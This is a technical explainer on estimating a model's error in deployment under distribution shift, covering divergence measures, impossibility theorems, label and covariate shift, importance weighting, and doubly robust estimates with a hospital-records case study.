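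To derive the formula, suppose the classifier labels a share u of deployment inputs and a share v of test inputs as "deployment". Its accuracy on balanced data is a = (u + 1 − v)/2, so u − v = 2a − 1. The H-divergence is twice the largest value of u − v for any classifier in H.

In the running example, the best domain classifier labels long questions "deployment" and short ones "test". It correctly labels 50% of deployment questions and 80% of test questions, so its accuracy is 65% and the divergence is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Half of that is the total variation distance, 30 points. The divergence ranges from 0, when the best domain classifier does no better than chance, to 2, when it is perfect.

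Ben-David and colleagues state how far such an estimate can be from the truth in their Lemma 1, which they adapt from a 2004 paper by Kifer, Ben-David and Gehrke on detecting change in data streams. With m inputs from each distribution and a class H of VC dimension d,

d_H(P, Q) ≤ measured d_H + 4 √((d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of possible inputs does not appear in the formula. For linear classifiers on nine features (d = 10) and 95% confidence, the square-root term adds 0.41 with 10,000 inputs from each side and 0.14 with 100,000. A measured divergence of 0.6 therefore guarantees that the true one is at most about 1.0 or 0.74.

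The lemma assumes that the evaluator has found the classifier in H that best separates the two samples. Ben-David and colleagues point out that this is computationally infeasible for most classes, so in practice people train a classifier on an easier loss and hope it comes close to the best one. Its accuracy on held-out inputs then estimates a lower bound on the divergence. With 10,000 held-out inputs from each side, u − v for a given classifier can be estimated to within two points, but a better classifier might reach a larger value. If a domain classifier is right 52% of the time, the two sets of inputs may be nearly the same, or the classifier may be poor.

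For the bound in Theorem 2, the domain classifier must also come from a class that can pick out the inputs on which any two classifiers in H disagree. When H contains linear classifiers, a neural network with two hidden units can do this, and the VC dimension is at most twice that of H.

### Maximum mean discrepancy and Wasserstein distance

Two other distances are common in practice. Both depend on how similar inputs are to each other, so they can distinguish a small change in wording from a change of subject even if no input occurs twice.

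The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The squared MMD is the average similarity between two test inputs, plus the average similarity between two deployment inputs, minus twice the average similarity between a test input and a deployment input. If the kernel is 1 for questions of the same length and 0 otherwise, the squared MMD in the running example is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18, and the MMD is 0.42. The collision test of Batu and colleagues is the special case where the kernel is 1 for identical inputs and 0 otherwise. With a Gaussian kernel, which declines smoothly as inputs get further apart, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical, though it is most sensitive to differences at about the scale of the kernel's width.

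The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the test inputs would have to move to match the deployment inputs. Suppose short questions have 20 words and long ones 120. Turning the test mix into the deployment mix means lengthening 30% of the questions by 100 words, so the distance is 30 words. If long questions had 1,020 words, the Wasserstein distance would be 300 words, but the total variation distance would still be 30 points.

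The Wasserstein distance is useful when a model's error changes gradually with the input. If the error rises by at most a fixed amount for each unit of distance, the covariate term is at most that amount times the Wasserstein distance. In the running example, the error rises by 25 points over 100 words, or 0.25 points per word. The Wasserstein distance is 30 words, so the bound is 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 points, which equals the covariate term.

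The two distances differ most in how many inputs they need. For a bounded kernel, the error in the estimated MMD shrinks roughly as 1/√m whatever the number of features, so halving the error takes four times as many inputs. For the Wasserstein distance with r features (three or more), the error shrinks roughly as m^(−1/r), because a typical point's nearest neighbour in the other sample is about that far away even when both samples come from the same distribution. With ten features, halving the error takes about 1,000 times as many inputs. However, adding features that do not differ between test and deployment usually makes the MMD smaller and therefore harder to distinguish from zero.

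### One set of data, two deployment errors

Even a perfect estimate of every distance between test and deployment inputs would not reveal the correct answers in deployment. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows how much can depend on those answers. The example below is a version of the paper's construction with round numbers.

1. Number 2,000 points along a line. The odd-numbered points are the test inputs and the even-numbered points are the deployment inputs, all equally likely within their own distribution.
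2. Let H contain the classifiers that output 1 to the left of some cut-off and 0 to the right of it. Two of these disagree exactly on the interval between their cut-offs. Any interval contains almost as many odd points as even ones, so half the HΔH-divergence is only 0.1 points.
3. Let the correct answer be 0 for every test input.
4. Consider two worlds. In one, the correct answer is 0 for every deployment input as well. In the other, it is 1 for every deployment input. There is no conditional shift in either world, because no input occurs in both distributions.
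5. Take a model that always outputs 0. Its test error is zero. Its deployment error is 0% in one world and 100% in the other.

The labelled test cases and unlabelled deployment inputs are the same in both worlds, so no method can determine from them which world produced them. Any single estimate of this model's deployment error is therefore wrong by at least 50 percentage points in one of the worlds. Training a new model does not help, because any classifier's deployment errors in the two worlds add up to 100%. Of the terms in Theorem 2, only λ differs between the worlds, at 0% in one and 100% in the other.

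Ben-David, Luu and colleagues show that assuming a small λ is not enough to avoid this if the divergence is large. For example, the test inputs might cover the whole line from 0 to 1, while the deployment inputs all lie between 0.99 and 1, again alternating with test inputs there. The correct answer for test inputs is 0 between 0.97 and 0.99, and 1 everywhere else. For deployment inputs it is always 1 in one world and always 0 in the other. In each world, some classifier in H has a joint error of at most 2%. But a model that answers 1 below 0.97 and 0 above it has a test error of 1% in both worlds, and a deployment error of 100% in the first and 0% in the second.

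Theorem 2 guarantees a low deployment error when the test error, the divergence and λ are all small. The two constructions show that neither the divergence nor λ can be left out, even without conditional shift.

### How many samples overlap requires

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues argue that the conclusion does not depend on the lack of overlap in these constructions, because it still holds if each missing point has a very small probability in the test. Enough test data would then reveal the correct answer at every point, so the problem becomes one of sample size.

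Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove that the necessary samples can be enormous even under favourable conditions. There is no conditional shift, no input is more than twice as likely in deployment as in the test, and the learner knows a class of VC dimension 1 that contains a perfect classifier for deployment. In the form that Ben-David (2012) gives in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, no algorithm can reliably learn a classifier with an error of at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ, if the number of labelled test cases plus the number of deployment inputs is below

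√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) n),

where n is the number of possible inputs. For ε = δ = 5% and the trillion questions that 40 yes-or-no features can describe, that is about 940,000 samples. With 60 features it is about 960 million.

The theorem concerns learning, but evaluating a fixed model involves a similar difficulty. Suppose the test samples uniformly from n inputs, and the model gets half of them wrong with no discernible pattern. In deployment, users send either only inputs the model gets wrong or only inputs it gets right. No importance weight exceeds 2, yet the deployment error is either 100% or 0%. The evaluator can tell which only if some deployment input also appears among the graded test cases. As in the birthday problem, such a match is unlikely until the combined size of the two samples approaches √n.

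Ben-David and Urner also show that most of the required samples can be unlabelled deployment inputs, which are usually easy to collect. The negative result applies to inputs with no useful structure. If nearby inputs mostly have the same correct answer, the number of possible inputs no longer matters, and Ben-David describes a guarantee for giving each deployment input the answer of its nearest labelled test input. But part of the error in that guarantee shrinks only as m^(−1/(r+1)) for m test cases and r features. With nine features, halving that part takes 1,024 times as many test cases.

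### No accuracy estimator works for every shift

Several methods estimate a model's deployment accuracy from labelled test cases and unlabelled deployment inputs. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that no such method can work for every kind of shift. Their Proposition 1 assumes the evaluator knows the test distribution and the distribution of deployment inputs exactly. The deployment accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is then identifiable if and only if the assumptions about the shift allow only one distribution of outcomes given the input in deployment. If they allow two, some classifier has a different accuracy under each.

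Even knowing that the shift is either a covariate shift or a label shift, without knowing which, is not enough. Garg and colleagues demonstrate this with inputs drawn from two overlapping bell curves. A model that diagnoses pneumonia from a cough is a simpler example. As in the earlier example, 90% of patients with pneumonia cough and 10% of other patients do. In the test, 25% of patients have pneumonia, so 30% cough. The model diagnoses pneumonia whenever a patient coughs, and its error is 10%. In deployment, 50% of patients cough.

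Under label shift, the symptoms of patients with pneumonia and of patients without it have not changed, so pneumonia must have become more common and now affects 50% of patients. The model still misses 10% of the patients who have it and wrongly diagnoses 10% of those who don't, so its error stays at 10%. Under covariate shift, the probability of pneumonia for a coughing patient has not changed. In the test, the model was wrong about 25% of the patients who coughed and 3.6% of those who did not. With half the patients now coughing, its error is 0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 3.6% = 14.3%. Both error rates are consistent with the same data.

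Garg and colleagues conclude that every method of this kind relies on an assumption about the shift, stated or unstated. That includes their own method, average thresholded confidence, which they found accurate on many datasets. Their result implies that deployment inputs cannot confirm that a particular estimate is right, not that such estimates are usually wrong.

How uncertain the deployment labels remain also depends on which classifiers are plausible before seeing the data. *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) proposes measuring this uncertainty after seeing the labelled test cases and the deployment inputs, averaged over the classifiers that could still be correct. This quantity gives a lower limit on any learner's error. If the two worlds in the alternating-points example are equally plausible, each deployment label remains as uncertain as a coin toss.

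### Prediction sets have the same problem

Some systems return a set of plausible answers instead of one, and make the set large enough to contain the correct answer, say, 90% of the time. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) ask whether unlabelled deployment inputs are enough to choose sets that meet this 90% target for each class separately, such as each possible disease.

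A system can always include the right disease by listing every disease, but such a list is useless, so Han and colleagues study how small the sets can be. They divide the deployment inputs into two regions, one where a given class is easy to recognise and one where it is hard. They then compare two possible worlds. In the first, the class occurs only in the easy region, and small sets are enough to achieve the required coverage. In the second, it also occurs in the hard region, so the sets there must include it more often. Because the inputs are the same in both worlds, a system that achieves its coverage in both must return larger sets than necessary in one of them.

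A moderate number of deployment labels solves this. To guarantee 90% coverage of every class with 95% confidence, Han and colleagues' procedure needs at least 57 labels per class with ten classes, and 79 per class with a hundred, before it can leave a class out of any prediction set. The number of labels per class needed to estimate the right cut-off to within ε is proportional to (log K)/ε² for K classes, and they prove that no method with a fixed number of labels per class can do fundamentally better. Rare classes require more work, because an evaluator who labels random cases has to label many others to find them.

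### Assumptions that make the error identifiable

Under covariate shift with overlap, the conditional term is zero, so in the running example the deployment error equals the 17.5% that the evaluator can compute. Deployment inputs can give the evaluator reason to doubt overlap, for instance if some of them are unlike anything in the test, but they cannot show whether the model's error on a given input has changed. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues describe two cases with the same test data and the same deployment inputs. In one, training on reweighted data cuts the deployment error from 100% to almost zero. In the other, the correct answers have flipped, and the same training raises the error from zero to almost 100%.

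A known form for the relation between inputs and outcomes can substitute for overlap. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) notes that guarantees under covariate shift require one or the other. If an outcome is known to be a linear function of age, data on people aged 20 to 50 determine it for people aged 70, but those data cannot confirm that the relation stays linear up to 70.

Label shift is partly testable. Under label shift, the share of patients who cough in the pneumonia example must lie between 10% and 90%, however common pneumonia is, so a share of 95% would rule label shift out. A share of 50% is consistent with both label shift and covariate shift. More features make the check stricter, because the distribution of deployment inputs must be a mixture of the distributions found for each outcome in the pre-deployment test. The same data can determine the new outcome frequencies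 only if none of those distributions is a mixture of the others.

*Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (Lang and Liu, 2025) relaxes the label shift assumption to cover cases such as a pandemic that changes the symptoms of patients with a given disease. Each input may become more or less common within every outcome, as long as it does so by the same factor for all outcomes. The deployment distribution is still identifiable if every outcome continues to occur and the distributions of inputs given each outcome are linearly independent. The relaxed assumption is harder for an evaluator to check, because fewer patterns of deployment inputs can contradict it.

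Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead assume that at least one of several candidate descriptions of the inputs both predicts the correct answer and makes deployment inputs resemble test inputs. Unlabelled inputs can then be enough. For instance, if the inputs are points on a plane, and the deployment points have new horizontal positions but familiar vertical ones, horizontal position cannot be the right description. This works only if at least one candidate meets both conditions.

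Assuming a limit on how much the error can change gives a range for the deployment error instead of a single number. In the running example, if the error on questions of each length can change by at most 10 points, the deployment error lies between 10% and 27.5%, which includes the true value of 22.5%. The limit has to come from experience with earlier releases or knowledge of the subject, since deployment inputs contain no information about it.

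### Algorithms that may refuse to certify

Some shifts make a guarantee impossible, so an algorithm can check the data first and give a guarantee only if the check passes. Klivans and others introduced this approach in 2024 as testable learning with distribution shift, and Han and colleagues describe it as complementary to their negative result.

The algorithm receives labelled test cases and unlabelled deployment inputs, and either rejects the data or outputs a classifier. If it outputs a classifier, then with high probability the classifier's deployment error must be at most λ (in some versions, a multiple of λ) plus a small excess. The algorithm must also accept with high probability when the deployment inputs have the same distribution as the test inputs, so it can't meet the requirements by rejecting everything.

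Such a check can be much easier than estimating the total variation distance, because it only has to detect changes that matter for a particular class of classifiers. For linear classifiers, it can compare the averages of each feature and of products of a few features. If the test inputs follow a well-behaved distribution such as a Gaussian and enough of these averages match, two linear classifiers that nearly always agree on test inputs must also nearly always agree on deployment inputs. In the running example, a strict check that includes length as a feature would reject the deployment inputs, because the share of long questions has risen from 20% to 50%. Later algorithms can accept some shift.

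Acceptance does not rule out conditional shift. With the alternating points, classifiers in H can almost never distinguish the two sets of inputs, so a check designed for H could accept in both worlds. The guarantee would be useful when λ is 0% and vacuous when λ is 100%, but the algorithm cannot determine which is the case. The 2026 multiaccuracy condition has a guarantee of the same form, so it has the same limitation.

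### What deployment labels buy

| Term | Data needed | Can it be estimated? |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | Graded test cases | Yes |
| Total variation distance | Inputs from both distributions | Only with few possible inputs or after grouping them |
| KL divergence | Inputs from both | Not in general; a certified lower bound is at most about ln N |
| H-divergence | Inputs from both | Yes, if H has a low VC dimension and the domain classifier is close to the best in H |
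| Maximum mean discrepancy | Inputs from both | Yes, with an error of about 1/√m |
| Wasserstein distance | Inputs from both | Only with few features |
| Covariate term | Graded test cases and deployment inputs | Yes, with enough test cases of each kind |
| Conditional term | Graded test cases and deployment labels | Not from inputs alone, unless an assumption determines it |
| Joint error λ | Labels from both | Not from inputs alone |
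| Deployment error | Deployment labels | Yes, directly |

Deployment labels make most of the other terms unnecessary. An evaluator with enough of them to estimate λ can simply measure the model's deployment error, without a bound and without any assumption about the kind of shift. If the labelled cases are a random sample from deployment, the number required for a margin of error of M at 95% confidence is about

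1.96² × R(Q) × (1 − R(Q)) / M².

For an error near 17.5% and a margin of three points, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.175 × 0.825 / 0.0009, or about 620 labels. This number does not depend on how many features or possible inputs there are. A margin of one point would require nine times as many labels. The formula uses the normal approximation, which is good at this sample size. Hoeffding's inequality needs no approximation but allows for the worst case, so it requires about 2,050 labels for the three-point margin.

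In the running example, if the long questions are harder in deployment, 620 labels would give an error rate of about 22.5%, with a margin of 3.3 points, which is enough to reject the projection of 17.5%. Explaining the difference takes more data than detecting it. About 310 of the labelled questions would be long, so the new error rate on long questions would have a margin of 5.5 points. The old rate, from a test of 1,000 questions, had a margin of 6.4. The estimate of the conditional term would be about 5 points, with a margin of 4.4.

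Choosing between two models can take fewer labels if both answer the same questions. With no conditional shift, the rival model introduced earlier has a deployment error of 14%, compared with 17.5% for the original. Estimating this difference to within 3.5 points takes about 830 labels for each model if they answer separate random samples. If they answer the same questions, and exactly one model is right on 10% of them, about 310 questions are enough.

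Rare behaviours require many more graded conversations. If graders find no instance of some bad behaviour in 620 random conversations, its true rate could still be almost 0.5%. Williams and colleagues set a threshold of about 3 in 100,000 conversations. Estimating a rate that low to within half its value would take about 500,000 graded conversations.

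## Theory: reweighting test results to match deployment

If test and deployment differ only in their mix of inputs, an evaluator can estimate the deployment error by giving more weight to the kinds of input that are too rare in the test. Pollsters do something similar when they count each young respondent more than once because too few young people answered a survey. This method, called importance weighting, requires graded test cases and some unlabeled deployment inputs, and it assumes covariate shift and overlap.

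### The weighted average

Let w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) be the importance weight of input x and, as before, let e(x) and e′(x) be the model's average loss on it in the test and in deployment. Then

R(Q) = Σ Q(x) e′(x) = Σ Q(x) e(x) = Σ P(x) w(x) e(x).

The second equality uses covariate shift, under which e′(x) equals e(x). The third multiplies and divides by P(x), so it needs overlap. If some deployment input never occurs in the test, the last sum omits it. That sum is the average of weight times loss over the test distribution, so the evaluator can estimate it from n test cases as

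(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) × lossᵢ.

*Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) gives a short proof that this estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated tests.

In the running example, a short question has weight 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and a long one has weight 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. A typical test of 1,000 questions has 800 short ones with 40 errors and 200 long ones with 60 errors. The weighted error count is 40 × 0.625 + 60 × 2.5 = 175, which gives an estimated error rate of 17.5%. The same calculation gives 14% for the rival model, so weighting also corrects the ranking.

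*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) credits the approach to Shimodaira (2000), among others, and its use for choosing between models to Sugiyama and colleagues (2007). Ordinary cross-validation trains a model on part of the data, scores it on the rest, and repeats this with different parts held out. Importance-weighted cross-validation multiplies each held-out loss by its weight to estimate each model's error in deployment, then selects the model with the lowest estimate.

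Evaluators who select the test cases themselves may know the weights exactly. Suppose a company has a log of 100,000 deployment questions, half of them short, and its staff select 800 short ones and 200 long ones at random to grade. That is 1% of all questions, 1.6% of the short ones and 0.4% of the long ones. Cortes and colleagues show that the weight is the overall chance of selection divided by the chance of selection for that kind of input, which is 1/1.6 = 0.625 for short questions and 1/0.4 = 2.5 for long ones. Conditional shift is not a concern here, because the graded questions come from deployment.

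With a separate test, the weighted estimate stays at 17.5% even when conditional shift has raised the true error to 22.5%, because the estimate uses only losses measured on the test.

### How many cases a weighted test is worth

A weighted average is usually less precise than an unweighted average of the same number of cases, because a few heavily weighted cases can dominate it. If all losses have the same average and variance, n weighted cases are as precise as

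(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

unweighted ones. This is the effective sample size. In the running example, it is 1,000² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 640.

In a large sample, the effective sample size is about n divided by the second moment of the weights, which is the average of w² over the test distribution:

E_P[w²] = Σ Q(x)²/P(x).

In the example, the second moment is 1.5625. Its logarithm is the Rényi divergence of order 2, D₂(Q‖P), another measure of how far apart two distributions are. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Maia Polo and Vicente, 2020) shows that the effective share of a sample approaches exp(−D₂) as the sample grows. In the example, D₂ is 0.446 and the share is 64%.

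The effective sample size depends only on the weights, so it does not reflect where the model makes its errors. In the running example, the long questions have larger weights and more variable losses. The 95% margin of error for the weighted estimate is therefore 3.7 points, about what 400 labelled deployment questions would give, not 640.

### Bounds for known weights

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, assume that the weights are known and ask how far the weighted estimate can be from the true deployment error. (Their paper uses P for deployment and Q for the test.) If no weight exceeds M, Hoeffding's inequality puts the estimate for a fixed model within

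M √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the deployment error with probability at least 1 − δ. With M = 2.5, 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, that is 10.7 points.

The largest weight is often a poor guide to precision, because it may apply to very few cases. A second bound relies mainly on the second moment:

R(Q) ≤ weighted test error + 2M ln(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2 E_P[w²] ln(1/δ)/n).

For the running example this adds 10.2 points, which is hardly better. Suppose instead that legal questions make up 0.1% of a test and 5% of deployment. Their weight is 50, but the second moment of the weights is only 3.4. With 10,000 test cases, the Hoeffding bound allows an error of 68 points, while the second bound adds only 5.5 points.

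Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the error, which shows that the second moment matters. Under mild conditions, if one of the models being compared is always wrong, there is a fixed positive probability that the estimate for at least one model is off by √((E_P[w²] − 1)/(4n)) or more.

Weights need not have a maximum. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) gives the example of two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 and 0.05. The curves are almost identical, but the weight, which is the ratio between them, grows without limit in the tail. Inputs that far out are extremely rare under both distributions, and the second moment of the weights is only 1.0025, so 1,000 weighted cases are about as informative as 998 unweighted ones.

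For unbounded weights with a finite second moment, Cortes and colleagues prove a bound that holds for every model in a class at once. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(Q) ≤ weighted test error + 2^(5/4) √(E_P[w²]) × [(p ln(2en/p) + ln(4/δ))/n]^(3/8),

where p is the pseudo-dimension of the class's losses, the counterpart of the VC dimension for functions with numerical values. With p = 10, 100,000 cases and the running example's second moment, the bound adds 23 points. Because the exponent is 3/8 instead of 1/2, halving the added term takes more than six times as many cases instead of about four. An evaluator with one fixed model can do better in large samples, because a finite second moment is enough for the usual normal approximation.

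### When the second moment is infinite

The second moment can be infinite even when test and deployment overlap everywhere. Suppose a single numerical input follows a bell curve with the same mean in both, with variance 1 in the test and variance v in deployment. Then Q(x)²/P(x) is proportional to

exp(−x²/v + x²/2).

This shrinks to zero far from the mean only if v is below 2, in which case the second moment is 1/√(v(2 − v)). Otherwise, the second moment is infinite.

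| Deployment variance (test variance = 1) | Second moment | Effective cases out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.15 | 866 |
| 1.9 | 2.29 | 436 |
| 1.99 | 7.09 | 141 |
| 2 or more | Infinite | Approaches 0% of the sample as it grows |

Cortes and colleagues discuss an example in which the standard deviation is 10 in deployment and 1 in testing. Among 1,000 test cases, the most extreme lies about 3.7 from the mean and has a weight of about 93. Roughly 70% of deployment cases lie farther from the mean than any of these test cases, so a few test cases have to represent most of deployment.

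They also ran an experiment in which they separated two classes of points with the line that had the lowest weighted error. When the test standard deviation was 0.75 times the deployment standard deviation, the second moment was finite and the method found a good line fairly quickly. When the ratio was 0.3, the chosen line's error in deployment was still close to 50% with 5,000 points.

An evaluator can overlook the problem, because the effective sample size calculated from a sample is always finite and can look large enough. In the example with legal questions, a test of 500 questions has a 61% chance of containing no legal questions. All 500 weights are then equal, so the calculated effective sample size is 500, even though legal questions make up 5% of deployment. The effective sample size calculated from the second moment of the full distribution is about 147.

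### Many features and long conversations

Small shifts in many features can add up to a large one. If a feature follows a bell curve and its mean moves by 0.5 standard deviations, the second moment of the weights is exp(0.5²) = 1.28, so 1,000 cases have an effective sample size of 779. When features are independent, their weights multiply, and so do the second moments. With 20 such features, the second moment is exp(20 × 0.25) = 148, and the effective sample size falls to about seven. Checking features one at a time can miss this shift, because the best domain classifier would be right only 60% of the time using one feature, compared with 87% using all 20.

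Maia Polo and Vicente prove that adding a feature never raises the effective share of a large sample, whether or not the features are independent. Suppose the evaluator first weights by length, then by both length and topic. The weight for a given length is the average of the more detailed weights across test questions of that length. Replacing numbers with their average cannot increase their average square, so adding topic cannot lower the average square of the weights.

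This gives evaluators a reason to leave out features that do not affect the model's error. Jiao and colleagues note that a shift in an irrelevant feature can make weighted losses more variable even if the weights are known exactly. If only one of the 20 features affects the error, weighting by that feature alone leaves 779 effective cases instead of seven, with no bias. But leaving out a feature that affects the error can produce a conditional shift, as leaving out education did in the employment model.

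Sequences cause the same difficulty. Suppose each test case is a conversation of ten independent questions, with the running example's mix of short and long questions, and the loss depends on the whole conversation. The weight of a conversation is the product of its ten question weights, so it ranges from 0.009 for ten short questions to about 9,500 for ten long ones. The second moment of the conversation weights is 1.5625¹⁰, or about 87, so 1,000 test conversations have an effective sample size of about 12. In deployment, 62% of conversations contain at least five long questions, compared with 3% in the test.

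If the error in each answer depends only on its question, the evaluator can avoid this by weighting each question separately. The 10,000 questions in these conversations then have an effective sample size of 6,400. Weighting questions separately would not work for a failure that builds up over several turns.

### Estimating the weights

Usually the evaluator has to estimate the weights from samples of test and deployment inputs. With a few groups, it is enough to count the inputs in each group. If the evaluator estimates that 45% of deployment questions are long, instead of the true 50%, the estimated error is 16.25% instead of 17.5%. When losses are between 0 and 1, errors in the weights can shift the estimate by at most their average absolute size over the test distribution.

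Counting how often each input occurs doesn't work when almost every input is unique. Most methods instead estimate the ratio of deployment probability to test probability directly, because if the two are estimated separately and then divided, small errors in a tiny test probability produce huge errors in the ratio.

One of them uses the domain classifier, which was used earlier to measure the distance between the two sets of inputs. Let g(x) be its estimated probability that input x comes from deployment. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of test and deployment inputs, the weight is the odds, g(x)/(1 − g(x)). In the running example, a long question comes from deployment with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2) = 71.4%, so the odds are 2.5. If the numbers were unequal, the evaluator also multiplies the odds by the number of test inputs divided by the number of deployment inputs. The classifier's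 probabilities must be accurate, which is harder to achieve than identifying the more likely source. If it gives 80% instead of 71.4%, it still classifies a long question as deployment, but the weight rises from 2.5 to 4.

Other methods choose weights that make the weighted test inputs resemble the deployment inputs. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) classifies these methods by the measure of difference they minimise.

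| Method | What it minimises |
|---|---|
| Kernel mean matching | Maximum mean discrepancy between weighted test inputs and deployment inputs |
| KLIEP (Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure) | KL divergence from the weighted test distribution to the deployment distribution |
| Least-squares importance fitting | Average squared difference between estimated and true weights over test inputs |

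Kernel mean matching assigns a weight to each test input in the sample. The other two methods fit a function that also gives weights for new inputs. KLIEP maximises the average logarithm of the weight over deployment inputs, while keeping the average weight over test inputs at 1. If a and b are the weights for short and long questions, KLIEP maximises 0.5 ln a + 0.5 ln b subject to 0.8a + 0.2b = 1, and the solution is again a = 0.625 and b = 2.5.

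The evaluator doesn't know the true weights, so they can't directly calculate the squared difference that least-squares fitting minimizes. But half of it equals ½E_P[ŵ²] − E_Q[ŵ] plus a constant, where ŵ is the estimated weight, and the evaluator can estimate both averages from samples. In the running example, the expression without the constant is ½(0.8a² + 0.2b²) − 0.5(a + b), which is smallest at the same two weights.

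With two groups whose shares are known exactly, all these methods give the same result. With free text or images, their results depend on the features, the kernel and the amount of data. According to *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"*, estimating the ratio is as hard as estimating a probability distribution, which is very hard with many features.

### Clipping and self-normalising

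Many practitioners clip large weights, replacing any weight above a limit with the limit. This makes the estimate less variable but biases it. Clipping the running example's weights at 2 gives 0.5 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 14.5%, which is three points too low. The standard error falls only from 1.9 to 1.5 points, so clipping adds more error than it removes here.

Losses are never negative, so clipping correct weights can only lower the expected estimate, which makes a model look safer than it is. Clipping at 2 removes 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of the total weight, so the bias is at most 10 points. It would reach that maximum only if the model got every long question wrong.

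In a line-fitting experiment by Cortes and colleagues, clipping made no difference until it affected the largest 1% of the weights, and then it made the results worse. They expect clipping to help less when large weights reflect a real difference between the distributions than when they come from estimation error. In the same experiment, they got faster improvement by grouping weights of similar size and replacing each weight with its group's average. Like clipping, this adds some bias to reduce variance, but it keeps the total weight the same.

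Self-normalising means dividing the sum of the weighted losses by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of cases. Suppose a test of 1,000 questions happens to contain 230 long ones, so that the weights add up to 1,056. For a model that is always wrong, dividing by 1,000 gives an estimated error of 105.6%, while dividing by 1,056 gives 100%. Self-normalising also means that the evaluator needs to know the weights only up to a constant factor.

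The self-normalised estimate has a small bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With 1,000 questions, the bias for the model in the running example is about −0.01 points. The margin of error falls from 3.7 points to 3.4, as if the evaluator had labelled 480 deployment questions instead of 400.

Self-normalising does not help if the test contains almost no relevant cases. Cortes and colleagues consider two bell curves whose means are far apart. Nearly every test case has a weight close to zero, so without normalising, the estimated error and success rates can both be near zero. Normalising makes them add up to 100%, but a single case may determine the result.

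### Doubly robust estimates

Instead of weighting test cases, an evaluator can train a second model to predict the loss on each input and average its predictions over deployment inputs. If this loss model predicts an error of 5% on short questions and 30% on long ones, and deployment has equal numbers of each, the estimated deployment error is 17.5%. But any mistakes in the loss model carry over to the estimate.

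A doubly robust estimate combines the two approaches. Let μ(x) be the predicted loss and ŵ(x) the estimated weight. The estimate is

(average of μ(x) over deployment inputs) + (average of ŵ(x) × [loss − μ(x)] over test cases).

The second average uses the test to correct the loss model's mistakes. If the evaluator fits both models on separate data, the expected error of the estimate under covariate shift is

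Σ P(x) [ŵ(x) − w(x)] [e(x) − μ(x)].

The product is zero wherever either the weight or the predicted loss is right. If both are slightly wrong, two small errors multiply.

| Running example, true deployment error 17.5% | Weights only | Loss model only | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weights; loss model predicts 10% for everything | 17.5% | 10% | 17.5% |
| All weights equal to 1; correct loss model | 10% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
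| Weight of 2 and predicted loss of 25% for long questions, otherwise correct | 14.5% | 15% | 17% |
| All weights equal to 1; loss model predicts 10% for everything | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A good loss model also makes the estimate more precise, because the weights then multiply only the part of the loss that the model fails to predict. In the running example, with correct weights, a correct loss model and plenty of deployment inputs, 1,000 test questions give about the same precision as 520 deployment labels. Double robustness does not protect against conditional shift, because both parts of the estimate rely on losses measured on the test.

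### Hospital records with missing outcomes

In many tests, some outcomes are also missing. A hospital knows a patient's troponin level, a sign of heart damage, only if a doctor ordered the blood test. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) derives a doubly robust estimate for cases where a model moves to a new hospital and the old hospital recorded outcomes for only some of its patients.

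The estimate divides each importance weight by the probability that the outcome was recorded. If a patient's weight is 2.5 and doctors test half of all similar patients, the combined weight is 5. Besides covariate shift and overlap, the estimate requires that every kind of patient has some chance of being tested. Among patients with the same recorded features, doctors' decisions to test must also be unrelated to the outcome.

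Ulichney and Coston used the eICU database, which covers more than 200,000 intensive care admissions in the United States. They trained models at hospital 208, whose patients were close to the database average, and estimated the models' error at three other hospitals. Hospital 443 had younger patients and more African American patients, hospital 199 had more white patients, and hospital 283 had older patients and more whose ethnicity was recorded as unknown or "other".

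One set of experiments used real patient features and simulated outcomes, so the researchers knew the true error. Older patients had a higher risk. The researchers gradually made the chance of recording an outcome depend more on a patient's features, while keeping the overall share recorded roughly constant. They compared their method with one that corrected only for covariate shift, one that corrected only for missing outcomes, and one that multiplied the two sets of weights together but used no loss model.

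Their estimate had the least bias at all three new hospitals. Correcting only for covariate shift overestimated the error, and more so as the recording of outcomes became more selective. Correcting only for missing outcomes worked at hospital 208, where there was no covariate shift, but was biased elsewhere. The advantage was smaller for root mean squared error, which includes variance as well as bias. Correcting only for covariate shift did about as well as their estimate at hospital 443, and correcting only for missing outcomes did about as well at hospital 199. At hospital 283 the results were too uncertain to tell which method was best.

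Other experiments used real outcomes, including high troponin and low blood oxygen. When the outcome was a high level of BNP, a hormone that can indicate heart failure, the new estimate of the error at hospitals 443 and 199 was well above the unadjusted error at hospital 208. Nobody knows the outcomes of patients who were never tested, so these results show that the choice of method matters, but not which estimate is right.

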